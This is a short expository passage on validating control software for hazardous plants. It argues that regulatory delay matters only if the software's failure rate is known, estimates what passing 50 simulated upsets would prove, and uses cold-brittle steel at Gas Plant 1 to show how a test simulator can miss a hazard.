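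Suppose that 100 plants each have one dangerous upset a year, and that their crews fail to bring the plant to a safe state 5 per cent of the time. If new software would fail only 2 per cent of the time, delaying it by two years leads to ten failures in 200 upsets instead of four, so the delay causes six failures. But if the software would really fail 8 per cent of the time, using it would lead to 16 failures, so the delay prevents six.

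The case against stricter demands therefore depends on knowing the software's failure rate, and one of the main purposes of those demands is to measure it. This need not take decades. Software with a true failure rate of 8 per cent would have only about a 1.5 per cent chance of handling 50 independent and representative upsets on a good simulator without a failure, so passing such a test would make that rate hard to believe. Requiring this kind of evidence would cost industry much less than requiring an explanation of every output.

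Somebody still has to choose the 50 upsets and make sure the simulator includes the ways they can do harm. Before the accident, a test for Gas Plant 1 might well have included a pump failure. But unless an engineer had thought to include how brittle the steel becomes when cold, the simulated exchanger would have cooled to −48 °C and warmed up again without breaking, and the software would have passed the test.
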